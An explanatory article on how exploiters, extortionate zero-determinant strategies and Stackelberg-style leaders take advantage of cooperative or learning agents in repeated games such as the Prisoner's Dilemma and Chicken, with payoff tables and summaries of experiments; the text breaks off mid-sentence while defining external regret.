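# How exploiters take advantage of cooperative agents in games, and how learning agents can guard against them

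## What it means to exploit a cooperative agent

In game theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions and receives payoffs, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. Some agents are willing to cooperate, which means taking a risk or giving up some payoff so that everybody can do better. Some are willing to learn, which means changing their behaviour in response to what they observe. Cooperating and learning are beneficial in many settings, but other agents can take advantage of both. An exploiter is an agent whose strategy gains from another agent's willingness to cooperate or learn, and leaves that agent worse off. The agent it tries to take advantage of is its target.

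Economists, evolutionary biologists and machine-learning researchers do not all mean the same thing by "exploitation." Two small games show how the meanings differ.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. The name comes from a story about two suspects in separate cells, who can each stay silent (cooperate with the accomplice) or confess (defect). The table lists the row player's payoff first.

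| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player gets more by defecting, whatever the other player does: 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. But if both defect, each gets 1 instead of the 3 they would have got by both cooperating.

A strategy is a rule that specifies what a player does in every situation that could arise in a game. A best response is the strategy that gives an agent the highest payoff, given what the other agent does. A Nash equilibrium, or equilibrium for short, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best response to the others, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the best response to anything the other player does, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

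The security level is the highest average payoff an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do. It is also called the maximin value because it is the largest of the strategies' minimum payoffs. Cooperating can yield 0, while defecting always yields at least 1, so the security level here is 1.

In Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and each must choose to dare or swerve. These payoffs, where ε is between 0 and 1, come from *Open-minded updatelessness*, an essay by Macé, Clifton and Kollin on agents that make commitments before they have thought of everything.

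| | Swerve | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | −ε, −ε | −1, 0 |
| **Dare** | 0, −1 | −10, −10 |

In this game, the best response to a darer is to swerve, and the best response to a swerver is to dare, so there are two equilibria in which one driver dares and the other swerves. In a third equilibrium, each driver dares with a small probability, 1 in 19 if ε is 0.5. The security level is −1, since a driver who swerves never gets less than −1, while one who dares can get −10. A driver who can convince the other that she will dare gets 0, which is her Stackelberg payoff, the most she can get by committing first.

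### One hundred rounds

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) credits the game to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The colleagues often cooperated. Repetition allows for cooperation because players can reward or punish each other's earlier moves.

Four strategies are enough to illustrate most of the main lessons of the repeated game. Always-cooperate and always-defect ignore the other player's moves. Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the other player defects once, then defects in every later round. The table below shows what each row strategy earns over 100 rounds against each column strategy.

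| | Always-cooperate | Always-defect | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always-cooperate** | 300 | 0 | 300 | 300 |
| **Always-defect** | 500 | 100 | 104 | 104 |
| **Tit for tat** | 300 | 99 | 300 | 300 |
| **Grim trigger** | 300 | 99 | 300 | 300 |

Against always-defect, tit for tat gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each of the other 99. It loses one round. This holds more generally: tit for tat defects only in reply to a defection, so the rounds in which the other player takes 5 from it can outnumber the rounds in which it takes 5 back by at most one. However long the game and however cunning the opponent, tit for tat never ends more than 5 points behind, and its total never falls more than 1 point below what constant defection would have guaranteed. (It never ends ahead, either.)

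Grim trigger earns the same as tit for tat in the table, and their results differ only when a player defects by mistake. Suppose two players cooperate for 49 rounds, and then one of them, who is playing tit for tat, defects by mistake in round 50. If the other player also uses tit for tat, they take turns defecting until the end and finish with 277 and 272 points. If the other player uses grim trigger, they never return to cooperation and both finish with 201.

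A standard argument shows that these strategies are not equilibria if both players know the game lasts exactly 100 rounds. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so rational players defect there. They then have no future cooperation to protect in the second-to-last round, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The argument fails if no round is known to be the last. If the game continues after each round with probability p, then with these payoffs grim trigger is a best response to itself when p is at least 1/2, and tit for tat when p is at least 2/3. But always-defect remains an equilibrium too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a "folk theorem" gives an equilibrium for every rate of mutual cooperation from none to all. A player can therefore infer very little about whether it is being treated well from the fact that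 it is in equilibrium.

Tit for tat became famous by winning both of the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran in the early 1980s. In the first, the top eight places went to the eight programs that were never the first to defect. The best strategy still depends on the opponents, though. Against unconditional cooperators, always-defect earns 500 points over 100 rounds, while tit for tat earns only 300.

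### Four meanings of exploitation

By the most cautious definition, an agent is exploited when it earns less than its security level. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that always cooperates against one that always defects gets 0 a round when it could have guaranteed itself 1. Work on poker-like games uses a closely related test. *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (2026) defines a strategy's exploitability as the amount that a best-responding adversary wins beyond the game's value to that adversary. In a zero-sum game, this is also how far the target falls below its own security level. The two amounts differ in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where the defector gains 4 from the target's cooperation but the target loses only 1.

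Always-defect is perfectly safe by this test, but with a partner who plays tit for tat it earns 104 points where cooperation would have earned 300, a loss of about 2 points a round. The same trade-off exists in the card games, where an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability but gives up the extra winnings a best response would get against a weaker opponent.

By a stricter standard, an agent is exploited if it earns less than mutual cooperation, or some other fair share, would give. Suppose the target always cooperates and its partner alternates between cooperating and defecting. The target averages 1.5 and the partner 4. The target is above its security level, but it gets half of what mutual cooperation would give. *Balancing adaptability and non-exploitability in repeated games* (DiGiovanni and Tewari, 2022) calls an algorithm non-exploitable if the opponent has no incentive to use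 a method that holds the algorithm to a "fair" value or less. Without the condition about incentives, two always-defectors would count as exploiting each other, because each gets 1 instead of 3. That would be odd, since neither profits from the arrangement.

What counts as fair is also open to dispute. In Chicken with ε at 0.9, two drivers might coordinate so that exactly one swerves each round, but one driver gets to dare in six rounds out of ten. The other then averages −0.6, which is better than the −0.9 from mutual swerving but worse than the −0.5 from taking equal turns. Whether she has grounds for complaint depends on which of those two payoffs she takes as her fair share.

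An agent can also be called exploited if it earns less than the other player. By this definition, always-defect exploits tit for tat, earning 104 to tit for tat's 99. Extortion strategies are also exploitative in this sense, because they ensure that whenever the other player gains from cooperating, the extortioner gains more. The comparison matters most where success means spreading at a rival's expense. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) applies it to learning rules. A rule that exploits another, or is fair to it, earns at least as much as the other when they meet. If the first rule also does as well as possible against copies of itself, the second has no advantage as a rare newcomer in a population using the first, because it can earn no more than the residents earn from one another.

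Losing a single match can be harmless. In a population of tit-for-tat players, a lone defector beats every opponent by 5 points but scores only 104 per match, while the tit-for-tat players each score 300 when they play each other.

In the remaining meaning, an agent is exploited when it ends up worse off because it learned. Imagine a player who sees its partner cooperate for 20 rounds, decides the partner is trustworthy, and then always cooperates without checking. The partner defects for the remaining 80 rounds, and the player finishes with 60 points. If it had kept playing tit for tat and drawn no conclusions about its partner, it would have finished with 139.

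Macé and his co-authors give a subtler case in Chicken. Alice plans to dare whatever happens. The other driver can predict her perfectly and swerves, so she gets 0. But if Alice sees the other driver dare, it occurs to her for the first time that some drivers dare no matter what. If she decides that she should have given such drivers a probability p above one in ten, a policy of daring (worth −10p) looks worse to her than a policy of swerving (worth −1), and she swerves. An ordinary driver who foresees this will dare in order to make her swerve, and Alice gets −1 instead of the 0 she would have got if she had never thought of such drivers. In a comment on the forum version, *open minded updatelessness*, a reader argued that any means of revoking a commitment gives up value in ordinary Chicken, and that this could be wrong only if the opponent might be irrational. Alice has just thought of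 exactly that possibility, so the value she loses by being open to changing her plan has to be weighed against the harm of a crash.

The table sets these cases side by side, with the target's average payoff per round.

| Case | Payoff | Below security level | Below mutual cooperation | Below the other player | Worse for having learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate meets always-defect | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no |
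| Always-cooperate meets a partner who defects every other round | 1.5 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Two always-defectors | 1 | no | yes | no | no |
| Both drivers dare | −10 | yes | yes | no | no |
| Alice swerves after her discovery | −1 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A defector learns to cooperate with an always-cooperator | 3 | no | no | no | yes |

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, the three payoff tests are nested. A player who averages less than 1 point a round must also be behind the other player, and a player who is behind must average less than 3, because the two never share more than 6 points a round. The tests are not nested in Chicken, where a crash puts both drivers far below their security level but neither behind the other. In the last row, the reformed defector drops from 5 to 3 and its partner rises from 0 to 3, so by the bare definition the partner has profited from the defector's willingness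 to learn, though few people would call that an injury. A loss through learning is worth preventing when the lesson was false or when somebody arranged it for gain, and we can't identify those cases from the payoffs alone.

### Exploiters and saboteurs

An exploiter tries to raise its own score, while a saboteur tries to lower its target's score even if its own falls too. Against tit for tat, an exploiter who understands the strategy cooperates, because cooperation earns 300 points and constant defection earns 104. A saboteur defects anyway, giving up 196 points to reduce the target's score from 300 to 99.

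Many defences work by making exploitation unprofitable. They don't stop a saboteur, who aims to hurt the target rather than to profit. DiGiovanni and Tewari's definition deliberately excludes saboteurs because it covers only what an opponent has an incentive to do. A target's security level, the payoff it can guarantee itself whatever the opponent does, still protects it from a saboteur. The distinction between hurting an opponent and profiting disappears in games of pure conflict such as poker, where one player's loss is the other's gain.

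### What one agent can secure alone

One question in the cases that follow is what an agent can guarantee by its own choice of strategy, without knowing whom it will meet. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, it can guarantee a payoff of only 1 per round, because an opponent that always defects can hold it to that. A fair share is harder to secure, even in symmetric games, which treat every player alike. *Securing Equal Share* (2024) finds that in symmetric games with many players, no method secures an equal share if the opponents can change their strategies arbitrarily fast. If they change slowly, a learner can come close to an equal share, for example by imitating them.

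Always-cooperate and grim trigger behave identically until somebody defects, so a learner can tell them apart only by defecting. Defecting throughout earns 500 against always-cooperate. Against grim trigger, a player who defects in the first round can earn at most 104, when cooperating throughout would have earned 300. No learner can do as well as possible against both, because grim trigger never cooperates again after the defection that identifies it. (Regret, a learner's shortfall against the best single fixed action in hindsight, does not measure this kind of loss, for reasons that belong with the discussion of learners that minimise it.) *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) gives a negative result for the general problem, in which partners adapt to the learner's own behaviour.

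The other question is what an agent can gain only if both sides have assurance, that is, good grounds to expect that the other will return their cooperation. Over 100 rounds, a player needs little confidence in its partner to justify cooperating. Suppose it knows that its partner plays either tit for tat or always-defect. By choosing tit for tat over always-defect, it loses 1 point if the partner always defects and gains 196 if the partner plays tit for tat, so tit for tat is the better choice once the chance of a tit-for-tat partner exceeds 1 in 197. In a single round, defecting scores higher whatever the partner does, and confidence in the partner's goodwill doesn't change that unless the partner's choice depends in some way on the player's own.

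## Extortion of a player that adapts

Over a long game, tit for tat and its opponent average the same payoff, whatever the opponent does. Game theorists generally assumed that no equally simple strategy could enforce an unequal relationship between the two payoffs. Press and Dyson (2012) described a family of strategies that can, in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*. A player using one of their extortion strategies gains several times whatever the other player gains from cooperating. A target that keeps adjusting its play to raise its own payoff ends up cooperating in every round, while the extortioner still defects in some rounds.

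### How one player can tie two payoffs together

A memory-one strategy depends only on the previous round. It consists of four probabilities of cooperating, one for each of the outcomes CC, CD, DC and DD, with the player's own move first. Tit for tat is (1, 0, 1, 0). Win-stay-lose-shift, which repeats a move that earned 3 or 5 and changes a move that earned 0 or 1, is (1, 0, 0, 1).

The easiest derivation comes from Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund (2012), in *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*. It starts from the fact that a player can't switch from cooperating to defecting more often than she switches back, except by one. Suppose the last outcome was CC. The player cooperated in that round, and she will cooperate in the next one with probability p(CC), so her chance of cooperating changes by p(CC) − 1. After CD it changes by p(CD) − 1. After DC and DD, where she has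 just defected, it rises from 0 to p(DC) or p(DD). All these changes, added up over N rounds, equal the difference between her chance of cooperating at the end and at the beginning. That difference is at most 1 in either direction, so the average change per round shrinks to zero as N grows. If a, b, c and d are the long-run shares of rounds that end in CC, CD, DC and DD, then

a(p(CC) − 1) + b(p(CD) − 1) + c·p(DC) + d·p(DD) = 0.

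The other player's strategy affects the four shares, but it can't break the equation. The player can therefore choose her four probabilities so that the equation becomes a statement about payoffs. To extort with factor χ (the Greek letter chi), she works out the quantity (own payoff − 1) − χ(other's payoff − 1) for each outcome, multiplies it by a small positive number φ, and uses the result as the change in her chance of cooperating. The equation then reads

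own average − 1 = χ(other's average − 1).

Each player's average above 1, the payoff for mutual defection, is that player's surplus. The extortioner's surplus is always χ times the target's.

The next table does the sum for χ = 3 and φ = 1/26, which is Press and Dyson's own example.

| Last outcome | Extortioner's payoff | Target's payoff | (own − 1) − 3(other − 1) | Change in chance of cooperating | Chance of cooperating next |
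|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 3 | 3 | −4 | −4/26 | 11/13 |
| CD | 0 | 5 | −13 | −13/26 | 1/2 |
| DC | 5 | 0 | 7 | 7/26 | 7/26 |
| DD | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Any φ up to 1/13 enforces the same relation. A larger one would make the probability after CD negative.

Press and Dyson derived the result differently, and their method gave these strategies the name "zero-determinant." They wrote the players' average payoffs as ratios of determinants, which are numbers calculated from square tables of figures. One column of the table depends only on the first player's strategy, and another contains the payoffs. If she makes those two columns equal, the determinant is zero, which forces a linear relation between the players' average payoffs.

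They also proved that a longer memory doesn't help the target escape extortion. Against an extortioner that remembers only one round, any strategy with a longer memory produces the same average result as some memory-one strategy. Changing strategy quickly, even every round, doesn't help either. In a short game, the scores can deviate from the relation only slightly. In the example, the changes add up to at most 1, so the expected totals can miss the three-to-one relation by at most 26 points, however many rounds are played.

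Extortion is only one use of the method. A player who cooperates with probabilities 2/3, 0, 2/3 and 1/3 holds the other player's average payoff at exactly 2. She can hold it at any other value from 1 to 3 in the same way, but she can't fix her own average. Press and Dyson suggest that a player could train an opponent this way, for example by setting his payoff according to some arbitrary feature of his last 1,000 moves.

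### Why the target gives in

If the target cooperates in every round, the only outcomes are CC and DC, and the extortioner cooperates 7 times in 11. She averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.73, and the target averages 3 × 7/11 = 21/11, or about 1.91. Her surplus of 30/11 is three times the target's 10/11.

The following table shows what happens if the target cooperates at a constant rate, regardless of what came before.

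| Target cooperates | Extortioner cooperates | Target's average | Extortioner's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| never | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 25% of rounds | 14% | 1.28 | 1.83 |
| 50% of rounds | 29% | 1.52 | 2.56 |
| 75% of rounds | 46% | 1.73 | 3.20 |
| always | 64% | 1.91 | 3.73 |

The target earns more with each step towards full cooperation. A naive learner improves its own payoff step by step and treats its opponent as part of a fixed environment, so it has no reason to stop before the last row. It also has to be the first to cooperate after mutual defection (DD), because the extortioner never does.

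The target can't do better than to cooperate fully. The extortioner's strategy forces 7c = 4a + 13b, so the target's surplus, 2a + 4b − c, equals (10a + 15b)/7. The shares can't add up to more than 1, so 11a + 20b can't exceed 7. Mutual cooperation adds 10 to the surplus's numerator for every 11 units of this limit it uses, while successful cheating by the target adds only 15 for every 20. The target therefore does best with b = 0 and a = 7/11, which is what constant cooperation produces.

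Even though full cooperation is best, a learner taking small steps could get stuck before reaching it. Press and Dyson had numerical evidence that this doesn't happen, but no general proof. In the experiment they show, the extortioner used χ = 5, and the target made small changes to its four probabilities, always in a direction that raised its own payoff. They ran it with ten different assumptions about which probabilities were easiest to change. Every run ended at the maximum for both players, 3.94 for the extortioner and 1.59 for the target, as did a much larger number of other runs.

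By the most cautious definition of exploitation, the target is not exploited, since its payoff of 1.91 is well above its security level of 1. Learning has also made it better off than it was as a constant defector. But it gets less than the 3 that mutual cooperation would give, and much less than its partner. A learner that checks only whether its payoff is rising will not detect the extortion.

### Refusing the terms

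Press and Dyson distinguish between a target that only adjusts its play to raise its own payoff and one with a "theory of mind," which realises that the extortioner could change her strategy in response to what it does. They argue that the second kind of target is in an ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. The target can refuse the extortioner's terms by defecting until she offers better ones.

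With χ = 3, a target that refuses to give in loses 0.91 points a round, and the extortioner loses 2.73. This gives her a reason to lower χ, possibly all the way to 1, where the terms are fair. Suppose that in a game of 100 rounds the target defects for the first ten and then gives in if nothing has changed. Ignoring the few rounds in which the players switch, the target loses about 9 points if the attempt fails and gains about 89 if the extortioner lowers χ to 1. Refusing is therefore worth trying if the chance of success is better than about one in eleven.

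If the extortioner can't or won't change, all refusals fail. In Press and Dyson's phrase, she may have "gone to lunch," leaving her strategy running. The target then loses 91 points over 100 rounds by holding out to the end, and the loss buys it nothing. An extortioner therefore has an interest in seeming unable to respond. (Rules for refusing unfair offers come up again with bargaining.)

The target must also work out that it is facing extortion. The extortioner in the example cooperates 85% of the time after mutual cooperation and half the time after the target has cheated her, so over a few rounds she could look like a somewhat unreliable cooperator. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the definition of extortion requires a precise algebraic relation between her probabilities of cooperating, while the target can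 observe only her moves.

### Generous and unbending strategies

The same algebra yields strategies that tie the payoffs together to the other player's advantage. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, call them generous. An extortioner claims a larger share of the surplus over mutual defection, whereas a generous player takes a larger share of the shortfall from mutual cooperation. With a factor of 3,

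3 − own average = 3(3 − other's average).

One strategy that enforces this relation cooperates with probabilities 1, 2/11, 1 and 4/11. The other player can do no better than always cooperate, which earns both players 3 points per round. A generous player never outscores her opponent, and she can do very badly. Against a constant defector, she averages 0.69 points per round and he averages 2.23. He would have earned more by cooperating, but for as long as he defects, she averages 0.31 points per round below her security level. Tit for tat would fall short by only 1 point over the whole game.

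Press and Dyson keep the extortioner fixed and let the target adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, do the reverse and ask which fixed strategies would lead an adapting extortioner to be fair. They call a strategy "unbending" if an extortioner who faces it earns less the higher she sets χ, and if her choice of φ doesn't affect either player's payoff. Her best reply is then to lower χ towards 1.

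Generous strategies have this property. The table shows an extortioner's results against a full cooperator and against the generous player just described. The extortioner's average is listed first.

| Extortion factor χ | Against a full cooperator | Against the generous player |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (fair) | 3.00, 3.00 | 3.00, 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50, 2.25 | 2.60, 1.80 |
| 3 | 3.73, 1.91 | 2.50, 1.50 |
| 5 | 3.94, 1.59 | 2.43, 1.29 |
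| 10 | 4.13, 1.31 | 2.38, 1.14 |

A greedier extortioner earns more against the full cooperator but less against the generous player. But if the extortioner stays at χ = 3, the generous player also loses by being firm, since she gets 1.50 instead of the 1.91 she would get by cooperating fully.

Some unbending strategies are harsher on extortioners. Chen and Fu identify the PSO Gambler as one. Earlier researchers found this strategy by computer search, and it cooperates with probabilities 1, 0.5217, 0 and 0.1205. Against it, the extortioner with χ = 3 averages about 1.91, while the Gambler averages about 1.30. A tit-for-tat player would settle into mutual cooperation with the Gambler and earn 3.

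An unbending player can't count on every learner coming to cooperate. *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics* (Chen and Fu, 2023) analyses learners whose moves depend only on the other player's last move. It uses the donation game, a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the other b. In one example, b = 4, c = 1, and the unbending player cooperates with probability 1 after both cooperate, 3/4 after only it cooperates, 0 after only the learner cooperates, and 5/16 after both defect. A learner that never cooperates after a defection, but returns cooperation more than one time in seven, improves its payoff by cooperating more and can reach the full 3 points a round. If it starts below one in seven, it does better by cooperating less and can end up always defecting, for 2.22 points a round. Other unbending strategies, including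 the generous ones, lead such learners to cooperate from any starting point.

Whether an extortioner does better than her opponent depends on the payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players get 5 in total when only one cooperates, compared with 2 when both defect. Chen and Fu also consider a game with payoffs of 2, 1, 0 and −3, in which the total is −1 when only one player cooperates and 0 when both defect. In this game, an extortioner with χ = 2 averages −0.45 against a win-stay-lose-shift player, who averages −0.23. The linear relation still holds, but both surpluses are negative, so the extortioner loses twice as much as her opponent.

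In both analyses, the player who stays fixed gets the other to adapt to her terms. When two extortioners meet and neither gives way, each surplus must be a multiple of the other, which is possible only if both are zero. They defect forever and get 1 each.

### Extortion in evolving populations

In evolutionary models, strategies that earn more spread through reproduction or imitation, so a successful extortioner is likely to meet other extortioners. The table gives long-run averages with χ = 3.

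| Strategy | Against a copy of itself | Against the extortioner | Extortioner's average in that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Always-defect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | 3 | 1.45 | 2.36 |
| Always-cooperate | 3 | 1.91 | 3.73 |

An extortioner never earns less than its opponent in a single match. But in a large population of win-stay-lose-shift players, a rare extortioner earns 2.36 while nearly everyone else earns 3, and extortioners still earn less than the others however common they become. Extortioners can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but their advantage disappears when they make up four-ninths of the population, because they meet each other too often. In very small populations, lowering each rival's score matters more, so a lone extortioner outscores the others in a group with two win-stay-lose-shift players,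 but not in a group with three.

Hilbe and colleagues simulated populations in which players usually copied successful strategies and occasionally tried new ones. With five strategies available, extortioners were never the most common, but they helped cooperation get started. Extortioners can spread by chance among constant defectors, since both earn 1, and once defectors are rare, win-stay-lose-shift can take over. When players could adopt any memory-one strategy, selection favoured extortion only in very small populations, of up to about ten players with the simulation's settings. Adami and Hintze used equations and simulated agents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and also found that zero-determinant strategies do not prevail in large populations. The exception was players that can recognise their own kind by a tag and extort only strangers. *The Art of War* notes that how a strategy fares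 against itself then becomes crucial.

Extortion also does better when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as hosts and the microbes that live inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other. In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, fast-adapting microbes did well at first, but the slower hosts later evolved extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus on average. When both populations evolved at the same speed, neither could extort the other.

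Generous strategies do much better than extortion within a single population. Stewart and Plotkin call a strategy robust if no newcomer is more likely to replace it than chance would predict. They proved that in the donation game with weak selection, a generous zero-determinant strategy is robust if the other player's shortfall is at least (N + 1)/(2N − 1) times the generous player's, where N is the population size. In large populations this ratio is about one half, so the generous player can lose up to about twice what her partner loses. The generous strategy with a factor of 3 gives away too much to meet this condition. In their simulations, populations of 100 that began with extortion and could adopt any zero-determinant strategy moved to generosity. When they allowed all memory-one strategies, all but very small populations spent more than 100 times as long near the robust generous strategies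 as chance would predict.

The results above are for populations in which any player may meet any other. *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024) studies a structured population of extortioners, unconditional cooperators and PSO Gamblers. The Gamblers' long-term share stayed almost constant as the extortion factor rose, and their presence made cooperation more resilient.

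### People against extortionate programs

People might not adapt by gradually changing their play to raise their own payoffs, as Press and Dyson's target does, or by copying successful neighbours. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (2014), Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski had 60 first-year biology students at the universities of Kiel and Hamburg each play 60 rounds against one of four computer programs. The researchers didn't tell the students how long the game would last or that their opponent was a program.

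| Program | Students | Probabilities after CC, CD, DC, DD | Program's average per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong extortion | 16 | 0.692, 0, 0.538, 0 | 19.2 cents |
| Mild extortion | 14 | 0.857, 0, 0.786, 0 | 20.8 cents |
| Mild generosity | 14 | 1, 0.077, 1, 0.154 | 23.5 cents |
| Strong generosity | 16 | 1, 0.182, 1, 0.364 | 23.7 cents |

The strong extortioner's probabilities are 9/13, 0, 7/13 and 0, which the formula above gives for χ = 3 and φ = 1/13. Against each of the four programs, a student would have earned the most by cooperating in every round.

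The extortionate programs beat their human opponents, as the theory predicts, but they earned less than the generous programs. Students who faced strong extortion earned about 13 cents a round, and those who faced strong generosity earned about 28. On average, students cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortion and 67.7% against generosity. Against generous programs, the rate rose from 53.0% in the first ten rounds to 76.0% in the last ten. Against extortionate programs, it rose from 30.3% to 39.7%, an increase too small to rule out chance. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated, compared with one in thirty of those facing generosity.

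A student who cut cooperation by 10% against the strong extortioner lost 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents. The researchers think that a wish for fair outcomes was an important reason for refusing to cooperate, and more than half of the participants said afterwards that equality had affected their decisions. Slow learning alone doesn't explain why students cooperated less with the extortioners than with the generous programs, which were just as complex and offered similar rewards for cooperating. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, which reanalyses data from an experiment of this kind, also suggests that selfish learning may not fully explain how people adapt.

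A simpler explanation may be that the students were just reciprocating. They cooperated 81.1% of the time after the program had cooperated and 22.0% of the time after it had defected. A player who reciprocates will cooperate less with an extortioner, even if she never realizes that the terms are unfair. The extortionate programs also opened with a defection and the generous ones with cooperation, which could have affected how the students played afterwards.

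Later experiments suggest that resistance depends on what people believe about their opponent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, also paired people with computer programs, but found that extortion could earn more than generosity. Chen and Fu note that people in such experiments may stop punishing an extortioner when they know it is a preprogrammed computer. Press and Dyson's argument implies that they should, since holding out is pointless against an opponent that can't reconsider.

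People also try extortion on each other. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had people play 49 rounds and offered some of them a €10 bonus for being competitive. Players who behaved like extortioners beat their partners, but they earned significantly less from the game than generous players did in a version without the bonus, so only the bonus made extortion worthwhile. Partners kept punishing the extortioners at a cost to themselves, but the extortioners didn't become more cooperative in the last 19 rounds.

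Unequal power can make extortion profitable without a bonus. Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016), in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment*, gave some players a stronger position than others. In one treatment, the 13 strong players who extorted averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 cents for the 16 who did not. Weaker players earned 16.1 cents against an extortioner and 22.1 cents against a non-extortioner. D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that extortion succeeded only in games where it was part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, attempts at it led cooperation to break down.

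### More actions and more players

Extortion can also work in games with more than two actions. With K actions, a player's chance of choosing each action still can't keep rising or falling, so the bookkeeping argument gives one equation for each action. She can add these equations with any weights she likes, but the combination must match the payoffs and keep all her probabilities between 0 and 1. *Zero-determinant strategies in iterated multi-strategy games* (2014) gives a condition for when this is possible. *Autocratic strategies for iterated games with arbitrary action spaces* extends the method to continuous choices, such as how much to invest in a joint project, and *Autocratic strategies in Cournot oligopoly game* (2025) applies it to markets where firms choose how much to produce.

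Extortion is harder in larger groups. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides whether to contribute to a fund that benefits everyone. *Zero-Determinant Strategies in Iterated Public Goods Game* finds that, as the group grows, an extortioner is more likely to face an upper limit on the ratio she can enforce between her surplus and the others' combined surplus.

*On the existence of fair zero-determinant strategies in the periodic prisoner's dilemma* (2026) shows that even when a game's payoffs change over time, a player can sometimes enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs using move probabilities that do not depend on the current state of the environment. Such a strategy works however the environment changes. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) shows that zero-determinant strategies give more control than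 the linear relation implies, and describes this stronger control with an inequality. It also observes that when these strategies produce cooperation, they do so through the opponent's learning rather than its rationality.

A defender can use the same kind of control against an attacker. In moving target defence, the defender of a computer system keeps changing its configuration so that an attacker can't rely on what he has learned about it. *Zero-determinant Strategy for Moving Target Defense* (2026) models this as a repeated game with K actions and works out when the defender can enforce a linear relation between her payoff and the attacker's, including an extortionate one. It starts from the advantage a defender has when she commits to a strategy and the attacker plays a best response.

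## Leaders that exploit best-responding and no-regret learners

An extortioner's next move depends on what her target just did. But against an agent that learns to best-respond, a patient player can often do well by picking one action, repeating it every round, and waiting for the learner to adjust.

*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) calls this strategy "Bully." The leader works out the other player's best response to each of her actions and her resulting payoff, then always plays the action with the highest payoff. In Chicken, the other driver's best response to daring is to swerve, which gives her 0, and his best response to swerving is to dare, which gives her −1, so she dares.

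How long the learner keeps daring depends on how it learns. Suppose it uses fictitious play, which means it best-responds to the share of past rounds in which the other driver dared. With ε at 0.5, swerving becomes its best response once that share exceeds 1 in 19. If Bully's driver has swerved for the first 100 rounds, the learner is daring, and it takes six crashes before the learner swerves. She loses 54 more points in those crashes than she would have by swerving. From then on she gets 0 a round instead of −1, so she recovers the loss in 54 rounds, while the learner gets −1 a round, its security level.

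Littman and Stone tested Bully against Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually plays the action with the highest estimate. In their version of Chicken, each player got 3 if both swerved and 1 if both dared. If only one dared, the darer got 3.5 and the swerver got 1.5. They ran each match for 30,000 rounds and averaged the payoffs over the last 5,000. Two Q-learners with no memory of past moves averaged about 2.45 against each other, while Bully averaged 3.375 against the same kind of learner. Bully would get that average if it always dared and the learner swerved in 95% of rounds, daring in the other 5% because of random exploration. The learner would then average about 1.48.

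A leader that never adapts can also help the other player. In the assurance game, two players get 3 each by cooperating, but one who cooperates alone gets 0, so learners often settle on defecting. Pairs of the same Q-learners averaged 1.43. Bully always cooperates in this game, so the learner learns to cooperate too, and Bully averaged 2.85.

Bully's payoff of 0 in Chicken is the leader's Stackelberg payoff. Bully chooses only among single actions, but a player who commits first can also commit to a mixture of actions, which sometimes gives a higher payoff. In the game below, the leader chooses the row.

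| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the leader always plays Up, the follower plays Left and she gets 2. If she always plays Down, he plays Right and she gets 3. If she plays each half the time, he is indifferent, and she averages 3.5 if he plays Right. She can make him strictly prefer Right by playing Down slightly more often, which lowers her average only slightly. In general, the Stackelberg payoff V is the largest value of the leader's payoff u(α, b), where α is any mixture of her actions and b is a best response to α.

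### External regret and swap regret

Many learning algorithms come with a guarantee about regret. Suppose a game lasts T rounds, the opponent plays a₁, …, a_T, the learner plays b₁, …, b_T, and u is the learner's payoff. Its external regret is

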